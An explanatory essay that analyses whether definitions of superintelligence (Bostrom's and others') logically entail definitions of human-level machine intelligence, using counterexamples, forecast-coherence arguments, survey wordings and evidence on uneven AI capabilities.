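# When superintelligence definitions entail human-level AI definitions

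## What the definitions say and what it means for one to entail another

Researchers have spent decades trying to predict when human-level AI and superintelligence will arrive. Human-level AI matches or beats people across some stated range of tasks. Superintelligence surpasses people by a wide margin in most or nearly all domains. Forecasters usually assume that human-level AI has to come first, and survey designers often build in this assumption by asking when human-level AI will exist and then how many years superintelligence will take after that. Whether the assumption follows from the definitions depends on their exact wording, and many wordings are in use.

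Two definitions matter most here. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) tentatively described a superintelligence as an intellect whose ability "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Bostrom (2016) repeat the wording in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, their report on a poll of AI experts. The usual human-level counterpart is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say HLMI exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to disregard any part of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted onto a jury, and to judge what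 is feasible, not what people will adopt.

At first sight Bostrom's bar is plainly the higher one. But "virtually all" is less than "every", and Bostrom's sentence contains nothing about price.

### Five parts of a definition

Each definition can be split into five parts. The task type is the kind of task that counts, which might be mental work only or anything people do for pay. Coverage is the share of those tasks that the AI must manage. The baseline is the set of humans the AI is compared with, and the margin is how far above them it has to be. Further conditions include anything else, such as a limit on cost.

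Most of these parts correspond to questions that AI Impacts (2014) raised about the phrase "human-level AI". If machines replace every hairdresser but give slightly worse haircuts, very cheaply, whether that counts as human-level haircutting depends on the margin. If a few diners insist on human waiters, a definition with full coverage could stay unmet for a reason that matters little. And if an AI can do all that a person does, but for ten billion dollars a year, whether it counts as human-level depends on cost. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, complained that people routinely confuse human ability at any price with human ability at a human price, though the first could plausibly arrive years before the second.

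Split this way, the two main definitions look like this:

| Part | Bostrom's superintelligence | HLMI in Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Cognitive performance | Tasks in general, with no restriction to mental work |
| Coverage | Virtually all domains of interest | Every task |
| Baseline | "Humans", not further specified | "Human workers", not further specified |
| Margin | Greatly exceeds | Better, by any amount |
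| Further conditions | None on cost | Cheaper than human workers; unaided; feasible, whether or not adopted; intrinsic advantages of being human set aside |

Bostrom's definition is stricter about how far a system must outperform humans. HLMI is stricter about how many tasks the system must cover and at what cost, and arguably about the kind of task as well, so neither definition is simply a stricter version of the other.

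Bostrom's definition also concerns a single intellect, whereas HLMI concerns machines in the plural, so many specialized machines, each good at one job, could satisfy HLMI together. An intellect need not be a machine, so a biologically enhanced human brain could in principle meet Bostrom's definition without HLMI having been achieved. That case doesn't matter for forecasts about AI, where the relevant comparison is between a superintelligent machine and HLMI.

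### Entailment and the counterexample test

Definition A entails definition B if no possible system or state of technology could satisfy A without satisfying B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes a similar idea for arguments. On one account, a conclusion follows from its premises if it is true in every possible world where they are true. The entry also describes validity as the absence of a counterexample, meaning a circumstance in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For AI definitions, a counterexample system is an imagined AI that satisfies A but not B, and one is enough to refute the entailment.

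The imagined system only has to be free of contradiction. It does not have to be likely, or even buildable with any known method, because entailments between AI definitions depend on what the words in them mean. In the same way, anyone who understands family words can see that Greg's mother's brother's son is Greg's cousin. That water is H₂O may also be true in every possible world, but chemists had to discover it, and nobody could have worked it out from the meaning of the word "water". (Both examples are from the encyclopedia, which adds that many logicians would not call the cousin inference deductively valid in the strict sense, because it depends on what "cousin" means and not on logical form alone.) If engineers discovered that every superintelligence they could build was also cheap to run, that discovery would not add a cost requirement to a definition that lacks one.

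Two definitions of HLMI show how the test works. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 poll defined it as a machine able to handle "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts later wrote its own definition, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on its first survey, described the new definition as more demanding. It is more demanding in the sense that the old definition does not entail it. A machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person but costs ten times the wage would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition and fail the AI Impacts one on cost alone.

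The new definition nearly entails the old one. If machines can do every task better than human workers, they can presumably handle most professions at a typical standard. But Müller and Bostrom's wording requires one machine that can do this, and the warehouse of specialists contains no such machine, so on a literal reading the entailment fails. Few people would worry about this, since a central controller that hands each job to the right specialist might well count as one machine. Still, a definition that looks like a stricter version of another can fail to entail it because of an overlooked clause.

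The five parts make such clauses easier to find. If A is at least as strict as B on every part, A entails B. If A is looser on any part, there may be a counterexample there, but the imagined system must also satisfy the rest of A. Vague words complicate the check. Müller and Bostrom conceded afterwards that they should perhaps have said whether "most" meant most professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. An entailment might hold on one reading and fail on the other, in which case one should give both results.

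### What entailment implies for dates

S stands for a definition of superintelligence and H for a definition of human-level AI. The arrival date of each is the first date on which something satisfies it, or "never" if nothing ever does.

Suppose S entails H. Pick any possible future in which S arrives, say in 2050. On that date something satisfies S, so H is satisfied too, and H's first date is therefore 2050 or earlier. The same reasoning works for every other future and every other year. It follows that the futures in which S has arrived by year t are all among the futures in which H has arrived by year t, and a set of futures cannot be more probable than a larger set that contains it. For every year t, then:

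P(H by t) ≥ P(S by t)

A forecaster's median date is the year by which the probability reaches 50 percent. If S entails H, H's probability is never below S's, so H's median date can be no later than S's. The same is true of the dates for 10 percent and 90 percent. Forecasters can test their own beliefs by assuming that superintelligence exists in 2045 and asking how likely it is that HLMI exists too. If S entails H, the answer must be 100 percent.

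Here are three invented forecasters, with the probability each gives to arrival by three dates:

| Forecaster | Definition | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | HLMI | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Ana | Superintelligence | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| Ben | HLMI | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Ben | Superintelligence | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Carla | HLMI | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Carla | Superintelligence | 30% | 60% | 85% |

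Ana obeys the rule at all three dates. Carla breaks it at all three, and her median for superintelligence falls before 2045, earlier than her median for HLMI. Ben's medians are in the right order, 2045 for HLMI and later for superintelligence. But he breaks the rule at 2035 by giving superintelligence twice the chance of HLMI, which comparing only the medians would not reveal.

If S entails H, a bettor can make a guaranteed profit from Carla's forecasts. The bettor sells her, for 60 cents, a ticket worth one dollar if superintelligence arrives by 2045, and buys from her, for 50 cents, a ticket worth one dollar if HLMI arrives by 2045. Both prices are fair according to Carla's own forecasts, and the bettor starts ten cents ahead. The bettor keeps the ten cents if neither arrives by 2045, and also if both do, because the two payouts cancel. If only HLMI arrives, the bettor gains a further dollar.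 The bettor loses money, 90 cents, only if superintelligence arrives without HLMI, which the entailment rules out. Without the entailment, Carla's forecasts are coherent, since she may think that outcome is possible.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this sort of bet to score AI forecasters by the profit that a bettor could guarantee against them. One of its ten checks, called "consequence", is exactly the inequality above. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an election, where a candidate who wins by at least 5 percent of the vote has also won by at least 1 percent, so the wider margin cannot be more probable. The paper reports that AI forecasters commonly break even rules this simple, because people usually ask them each question separately.

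A broken inequality shows that at least one of the two numbers is wrong, but not which one. Yuan and colleagues found that this matters when correcting forecasts. Forcing the numbers onto the set of consistent forecasts removed every violation but lowered the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, by only 2.8 percent. A model that also used the reasoning behind each forecast lowered it by 9.3 percent, though some violations remained. Changing Carla's superintelligence date so that it falls after her HLMI date would make her forecasts coherent, but might not make them any more accurate.

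Survey researchers already rely on the date rule. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that earlier surveys with less demanding definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* applies the same logic to two questions in one survey. Some respondents dated HLMI, which covers all tasks, and others dated "full automation of labor", which covers all occupations. The page describes HLMI as "logically required" to come after full automation, but reports that respondents put it much earlier. The 2023 survey showed the same pattern, with the aggregate forecast reaching 50 percent for HLMI in 2047 and for full automation in 2116.

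By then Grace and colleagues had become more careful about the logic. They write only that HLMI "seems to" imply full automation or something close to it, and they call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. They also suggest that respondents may have read the occupations question as one about adoption, despite being told not to, or as including physical work that they had left out of "tasks". When forecasts come out in the wrong order, usually either the forecasters were incoherent or the definitions they had in mind were not related in the same way as the written ones.

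### Three claims about order

People who say that superintelligence comes after human-level AI may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

They may mean that S entails H. This is a claim about the wording of the definitions, and one settles it by looking for a system that satisfies S but not H. Facts about hardware or research budgets are irrelevant to it.

They may mean that human-level AI will in fact be built first, which is a forecast. Bostrom pictures progress as a train line on which superhuman intelligence is the stop just beyond "Humanville Station", and he expects the train to rush straight through. In an earlier essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) judged that the step from roughly human-level intelligence to superintelligence was likely to be much quicker than the progress up to human level. Both are claims about how the technology will develop,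 and both could turn out false without anyone having misused a word. Bostrom's book also allows for a different route. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes a passage from it in which the rapid climb to superintelligence begins from a system that may be "sub-human in most respects" but has a particular talent for coding and AI research. On that route, there might never be a distinct period in which the best AI is merely human-level.

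Or they may mean that superintelligence comes after human-level AI by definition. This is a stronger claim than entailment, which implies only that human-level AI arrives no later than superintelligence. Anyone with two million dollars has one million. A steady saver reaches the first million before the second, but a lottery winner can get both at once. Similarly, if the first machine to satisfy H also satisfied S, both would arrive at the same time and the entailment would still hold. The definitions alone would imply "after" only if one of them mentioned the order, for instance by describing superintelligence as a stage that follows human-level AI. Neither Bostrom's 2014 wording nor the HLMI definition does so. Otherwise, "after" needs the extra empirical premise that ability rises gradually enough for somebody to notice it passing the lower threshold.

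"By definition" is sometimes used correctly. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom writes that a superintelligence would, by definition, be much better than humans at inventing. This follows from the essay's definition, because the definition covers "every significant cognitive domain" and inventing is one.

### How the superintelligence wording changed

Inferences of that kind depend on a definition's coverage, which has changed over the years. In a 1965 passage that Bostrom reprints, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The first step follows from the definition. If the definition said "virtually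 all" instead of "all", that step would need the added premise that machine design is not among the exceptions.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, relaxed the requirement on how many fields a superintelligence must cover but kept the demanding baseline. A superintelligence had to be "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and the definition named scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields, so "practically" cannot be read as exempting those three. It could be made of any material (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue), and the definition took no position on whether it was conscious. The definition excluded companies and the scientific community. Bostrom argued that they achieve things no individual can, but are not intellects and do far worse than one brain in many fields. For example,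 nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

The 2009 essay kept the best human brains as the baseline but changed the coverage to "every significant cognitive domain". The 2014 book changed the coverage to "virtually all domains of interest" and the baseline to "humans", and it no longer named specific abilities. Agar quotes a second formulation from a later chapter of the book, where superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". This version restores the best minds as the baseline but covers only "many" domains. An AI could satisfy it without meeting the book's first definition, by excelling in many broad domains while remaining poor at several others.

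Readers have sometimes confused these versions. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence. As AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records, the question attributed its definition to Bostrom's book but used the 1998 wording, which refers to the best human brains and names three abilities. Müller and Bostrom's poll had used another version, a machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". That version sets as high a baseline as Good's, but applies it only to most professions.

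## "Virtually all domains" against "every task"

Suppose engineers build a machine that is far better than every living person in 98 of 100 domains of interest, including number theory, military strategy and divorce law. Ordinary working designers easily beat it in the other two, interior design and fashion design. No other machine is better at either.

If 98 out of 100 counts as virtually all, this machine is a superintelligence by Bostrom's 2014 definition. But HLMI, as Grace and colleagues define it, has not arrived, because it requires machines to do every task better than human workers, and human workers are still better at furnishing a hotel lobby. So Bostrom's definition does not entail HLMI.

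Nothing else in the example can explain the failure. The machine beats everyone alive in its 98 domains, so it makes no difference whether the definitions compare AI with typical people or the best ones. Cost doesn't explain the failure either, since we can suppose the machine costs only a cent an hour. HLMI disregards any advantage that comes simply from being human, but clients would still prefer the human designers' rooms if they saw only photographs of the finished work. The example does require that there be no other good machine designers, because a separate program with good taste could satisfy HLMI together with this one. It also assumes that the machine cannot quickly fill the gap itself, which might not be true of a real superintelligence.

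### How many exceptions "virtually all" allows

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how many domains count as "virtually all", so reasonable people could draw the line at 90, 95 or 99 out of 100. The choice doesn't affect the comparison with "every task". The phrase must allow at least one exception, or the word "virtually" would add nothing. A machine that fails at just one task in an excepted domain could therefore meet Bostrom's definition without being HLMI.

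The number of domains required matters when the human-level definition also allows exceptions. Suppose both definitions use the same list of domains, and the human-level definition sets an equal or lower threshold for success in each one. A machine that is far above humans in 98 of 100 domains is also at least as good as humans in those 98, so it meets any human-level definition that requires 98 domains or fewer, whether the wording is "most", "more than 90 percent" or "at least 98". In general, if superintelligence requires a share s of the list and human-level AI requires a share h, any machine that meets the first requirement also meets the second whenever s is at least as large as h.

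If both definitions use the phrase "virtually all", the entailment doesn't depend on the exact number of domains, as long as the number is the same in both. But if the phrase means 95 of 100 domains for superintelligence and 99 for human-level AI, the entailment no longer holds, because a machine that excels in 97 domains and fails in the other three would count as superintelligent but not as human-level.

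Coverage can also fail to carry over when the human-level definition includes only part of the superintelligence list, because the exceptions may all fall in that part. Suppose superintelligence allows e exceptions and the human-level definition covers k of the domains, where k is larger than e. The machine is then certain to succeed in only k − e of them, a share of 1 − e/k. With two exceptions, that share is 96 percent for 50 domains but 80 percent for 10, which few people would call virtually all. If the human-level list also contains something that the superintelligence list leaves out, the machine might fail at it completely.

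### Human-level definitions that allow exceptions

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies to a short poll of people attending a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in January 2011. The poll defined human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need "scientific creativity, common sense, or social skills".

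The machine with terrible taste meets this definition if "virtually all" means the same in both places, since interior design takes creativity, but not scientific creativity. Suppose instead that the machine designs superb rooms and clothes, but is weak in negotiation and counselling because it cannot tell what people want or feel. It is still far above everyone in 98 of the 100 domains, and Bostrom's 2014 definition names no particular abilities, so it is a superintelligence. But it cannot replace humans in tasks that need social skills, so it does not meet the Oxford definition, and the entailment fails.

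On a more lenient reading of the Oxford wording, tasks that need social skills count towards the total, with exceptions allowed among them as among any others. The machine could then pass if few enough cognitive tasks need social skills. But naming the three abilities would have had almost no effect on this reading, so the strict one seems more natural. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, which also names three abilities, comes closer to entailing the Oxford definition. It omits only common sense, but it names general wisdom, which is hard to imagine anyone having without common sense.

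A survey of 2,000 Americans, published in 2019, used a different loose wording. According to *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter that reports the answers, machines had to outperform the median human, task by task, at "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today". Respondents were to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for people. The chapter calls the definition from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers stricter, and it is clearly stricter about how many tasks machines must cover.

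The machine with terrible taste probably meets the American definition, since interior and fashion design are a small part of the economy. It is harder to say whether the machine with poor social skills does, because its two weak domains might include selling, calming angry customers and settling pay disputes, which are a much larger part of paid work. The answer depends on what percentage counts as "almost all". *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a survey of AI researchers from late 2019, also considers only economically relevant tasks, but it specifies "almost all tasks (> 90% of all tasks)" and compares machines with the median person paid to do each task. The machine can still pass if its two weak domains contain 5 percent of those tasks, but if they contain 15 percent, it can do at most 85 percent and fails, even though it is far above humans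 in 98 domains out of 100.

Comparing two surveys gives no sign that the looser wording made respondents more optimistic. Researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a 50 percent chance of machines reaching the 90 percent standard by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 survey with the same method, the date for "every task" was 2058, two years earlier despite the harder target. Different people answered the two surveys, so nobody was inconsistent.

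There is slight evidence in the other direction. In 2019 the team also asked 49 of the original respondents the "every task" question again, and their combined date was 2076, well after the 2060 that other researchers gave for the looser target. However, these 49 had already given a somewhat late date of 2062 in 2016, and the shift was not statistically significant.

The American public was far more optimistic. Combined in the same way as the researchers' forecasts, its answers reached a 50 percent probability in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers surveyed in 2016. *High-level machine intelligence* argues that the wording probably doesn't explain the public's early dates, because a 2017 pilot study with another definition also produced early dates. But the pilot's definition, computers with the intelligence of "an average human being", is also loose, so the result doesn't show how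 the public would have answered a question about every task.

### Manual work and single tasks

Even a machine that is far above humans in 100 domains out of 100 could fall short of HLMI, because Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance and the HLMI definition is not limited to that. For example, the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues included installing the electrical wiring in a new home as one of its individual tasks. A system in a data centre might know the regulations and plan the job better than any electrician, but be unable to pull a cable through a wall. If no robot can install the wiring either, HLMI has not been achieved.

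One could object that controlling a pair of hands is itself a cognitive skill, since it takes a brain. Manual dexterity would then be one of Bostrom's domains, and "virtually all" would allow a superintelligence to lack it. One could also read "every task" as every mental task, as some survey respondents may have done. That would exclude manual work from the comparison, but the two weak domains in the original example would still refute the entailment.

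Domains are also much broader than tasks. A machine can be better than doctors at medicine overall but worse at spotting one rare disease. Suppose medicine consists of 50 tasks and good doctors score 60 points on each. The machine scores 95 on 49 of the tasks and 40 on the last. Its average is 93.9, so most people would say it greatly exceeds doctors in medicine. But doctors still do one task better, and that is enough to keep HLMI from arriving. The same could be true in every domain on the list, leaving 100 tasks that people do better than machines.

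A world chess champion is a far better player than someone at the local club, even if the club player knows one obscure endgame better. It would similarly be odd to say that a machine greatly exceeds humans in a domain only if it does so at every task within it, although that reading would repair the medical example.

The HLMI definition also doesn't specify how small a task can be. "Treat patients" might be one task or many, and dividing the work more finely creates more chances for a human to be better at some part of it.

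### A single score

Some researchers measure intelligence with one number instead of a list. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a score for any agent at all, whether a person, an animal or a program. The agent acts in an environment, which might be a game or a maze, and receives rewards that add up to at most 1. Its universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, weighted and added together:

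Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, a preference they regard as part of intelligence.

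Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, has very low universal intelligence because it could only play chess, a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight in the score. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

The paper does not define superintelligence, but one could define it as a universal intelligence far above any human's. An agent could meet this definition without being better than humans at every task. If there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. A machine that earned the full reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one would score 0.125. A person who earned half the reward in the simple environment and all of it in the complex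 one would score about 0.063. The machine would score nearly twice as high despite failing completely where the person succeeds. Conversely, an agent that beats humans in every environment must have a higher score.

When the full set of environments is used, an agent's score could be a very poor guide to its ability to do human work. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, which is probably too short to describe anybody's job, so an agent might have a superb score and be unable to do any job. The paper also notes that the score depends on the programming language, or strictly the reference machine, used to measure complexity. Someone could choose a language in which interior design has a very short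 description, and interior design would then count heavily toward the score.

An AI model's overall score can also hide weaknesses in particular areas. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on the index, ahead of 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering tests alone, Astra scored 164 to Fable's 167.

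### Uneven ability in current AI

A counterexample need not be realistic, but estimating how likely superintelligence is to arrive before HLMI requires knowing whether real AI systems are this uneven.

AI abilities are very uneven at the end of 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it within a day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent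 checks* (2026).

The Remote Labor Index directly measures AI's coverage of paid freelance work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 real projects worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The highest score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) was 41.3 percent, for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent in the same comparison, yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists a score of 98 percent for that model on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems.

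Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index.

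One explanation Hong and colleagues give for such gaps is that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Mathematics is an extreme case because a computer can check a Lean proof line by line, whereas no such check exists for whether a room looks good. This would make the machine with terrible taste a fairly natural example, and *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) offers some evidence of that kind of weakness. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable to turn the poet W. H. Auden's notoriously hard 1941 literature course into an enjoyable website. The scholarship contained no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but hadn't noticed any of them itself. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model's taste or his vague instructions.

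None of these systems is close to superintelligence. A score of 41.3 percent is far from "virtually all", so the evidence concerns unevenness at a much lower level of coverage. The weak spots are also shrinking quickly. The best agent scored 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index when it came out in October 2025. By the middle of 2026, the best score was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. If progress continues like this, AI might master the last few domains soon after the rest.

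Whether HLMI arrives before superintelligence depends on how soon AI reaches human level in the last domains and how quickly it goes from matching people to far surpassing them. Suppose that, ignoring cost, going from matching to far surpassing takes three years in each domain. If AI reaches human level in the 98th domain in 2035, it will be far above people in 98 domains by 2038, and superintelligence will have arrived. HLMI arrives a year before that if the last domain reaches human level in 2037, but seven years after it if the last domain takes until 2045. Superintelligence comes first whenever the last domain reaches human level more than three years after the 98th.

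Experts have not been good at predicting which domains AI will master last. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers expected AI to be able to wire a house in 17 years and to solve famous mathematical questions like the Millennium Prize problems in 27. OpenAI released a solution to one Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, less than three years after the survey. The survey also asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common type of answer, with 91 replies, was computer and mathematical work.

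### Are the exceptions trivial?

A critic could say that this reads too much into the word "virtually". Perhaps it is there only to allow for trivial exceptions. Nobody would refuse to call a machine superintelligent because it was bad at guessing the weight of a cake, and nobody would care if the same weakness delayed HLMI. AI Impacts itself worried that a definition covering every task could remain unmet for unimportant reasons. If the exceptions are always trivial, a superintelligence would be human-level in every way that matters.

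But Bostrom's definition covers only domains "of interest", which presumably never included guessing the weight of cakes. The exceptions that "virtually all" allows are therefore domains of interest themselves. They could include negotiation, since the definition doesn't require the exceptions to be the least important of these domains.

Which domains count as trivial also depends on why someone is asking. GDPx, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 domains, including chip design, biology and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it leaves out industries such as government and real estate because they want to track the domains where the most advanced models will matter most. The choice is sensible for that purpose, but someone who wants to know when civil servants might lose their jobs would need a list that includes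 government.

A skill that looks minor on a list of domains can be part of many jobs. Mollick defines artificial general intelligence as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do on a computer, and says this leaves out most jobs, since using a computer is only part of them. If a superintelligence could do everything except deal with people face to face, it would fall short in only one domain in 100, but nurses, teachers and police officers would all still do part of their work better than any machine could.

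The critic could respond by changing "every task" in the HLMI definition to "every task that matters", and adding to Bostrom's definition that the exceptions must not matter. If "matters" meant the same in both definitions and both applied to the same list of tasks, any system that met Bostrom's coverage requirement would also meet HLMI's. But the researchers who gave 2047 as their date for HLMI were asked about every task, and some may have taken that literally.

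## Typical humans, experts and the best human as the yardstick

The choice of which humans to measure AI against matters a great deal when a machine is better than some people and worse than others, although it made no difference in the example of the machine with terrible taste.

Chess ratings measure the gaps between typical humans, experts and the best human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a rating of about 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional. The highest rating any human had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A program rated 2200 would greatly exceed the typical human at chess but fall far short of the best human, since it should take about 98 percent of the points from an average player but only about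 2 percent from Carlsen at his 2014 rating.

### The baselines in use

The lowest baseline in common use is the typical person. The 2019 survey of the American public used the human of median ability. In the online discussion of *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, one participant had always taken "human-level" to mean the median person's level, or perhaps the mean. Another pointed out that a question about human-machine parity on Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a much higher bar. This second participant was not at all confident of passing, despite having a physics degree from a leading research university.

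*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI with individual well-educated people, not with their combined knowledge and skills, which no one person has.

Other definitions compare AI with the people who do the work for a living. The 2019 survey of AI researchers used the median person paid to do each task. Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI refers to "human workers", which could mean typical workers or the best ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a professional at the 90th percentile of their occupation.

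Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass "any man however clever", which makes the best person alive the baseline. A few writers set the baseline above any individual. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* uses "superintelligence" only for abilities beyond the combined abilities of large groups of top human experts.

Many writers don't specify which humans they use as the yardstick. Bostrom's 2014 definition refers only to "humans". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scenario for 2030 in which AI systems "match or surpass humans in cognitive tasks" and compares them to human remote workers, but doesn't specify how skilled those humans are.

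### Why beating the best entails beating the rest

If a machine does a task better than the best living person, it also does it better than a 90th-percentile professional or a typical one. A definition with a higher baseline therefore entails an otherwise identical definition with a lower one. The reverse is false, since a chess program rated 2200 plays better than a typical person but worse than the best human player.

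So "exceeds humans", with no baseline, doesn't entail matching the best human. Suppose an AI were as good in virtually every domain as a 2200-rated player is at chess. Someone who takes Bostrom's "humans" to mean typical humans could call it superintelligent, yet it would fail any human-level definition that requires AI to match the best specialist in each field. The word "greatly" would rule out such cases only if it meant a margin wider than the gap between the typical person and the best, which in chess is almost 1,400 points. Bostrom probably had the best humans in mind, since his 1998 definition mentions "the best human brains", but the 2014 wording doesn't specify which humans.

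The argument also assumes that everybody can be ranked on a single scale, which contests between individuals don't always allow. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts does not count this as proof that Deep Blue was the stronger player. AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above Kasparov's record of 2851. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes PsOpti, a poker program from 2002 whose odd style confused most of its human opponents. Gautam Rao beat it by exploiting its inability to adapt to its opponent. A program like that might beat a strong conventional player and lose to a weaker one who had spotted the flaw.

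Humanity working together is a higher baseline than any single person if the group can always hand the task to its best member. But groups are worse than individuals at some things, as Bostrom pointed out about the scientific community, and a group of ordinary experts may be worse than one exceptional person. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places people and AI models on one scale of ability at technical and scientific tests. It puts individual experts at 2.54, committees of experts at 2.97 and top performers at 4.53. An AI at 3.5 would therefore beat the committees but lose to the top performers.

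Human ability also changes over time. AI Impacts suspects that the best chess players owe part of their high ratings to learning from chess programs. The baseline can fall as well. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the program Chinook became world champion in 1994 when Marion Tinsley, by far the best player of all time, withdrew with cancer after six drawn games. Tinsley died the next year, and Chinook's lead over the best living player grew without any improvement in the program.

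The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this difficulty by fixing the baseline at how well professionals performed in 2025. If a definition of superintelligence also used a 2025 baseline, but a definition of human-level AI compared the AI with people at the time of assessment, the first might not entail the second. For example, an AI that beat every accountant of 2025 might still be worse than a typical accountant of 2040.

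### A typical human in the operating theatre

"Typical human" is ambiguous in another way. It could mean the typical person, or the typical member of the profession in question.

A machine could match the typical person at surgery and still be useless as a surgeon, because the typical person has never operated on anyone and would do more harm than good. The same is true of almost any profession that requires training, since none of them employs close to half the population.

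Müller and Bostrom's HLMI has to "carry out" most professions, which suggests that the yardstick is a typical practitioner. A machine that was only as good at surgery as a random person would hardly be carrying out the profession. But their definition uses the phrase "typical human". One expert in their poll objected to the phrase because they couldn't say what a typical human was, though Müller and Bostrom persuaded the expert to answer anyway.

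Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by naming the practitioner. The survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* asked about particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon. Readers would understand "better than a surgeon" as a comparison with trained surgeons rather than with the average person attempting surgery.

The gap between the typical person and the typical practitioner is large even when both are highly educated. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science with four options per question. In results that General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected, people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field scored 70 percent in one study and 81 percent in another. People with the same level of education in other fields scored 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

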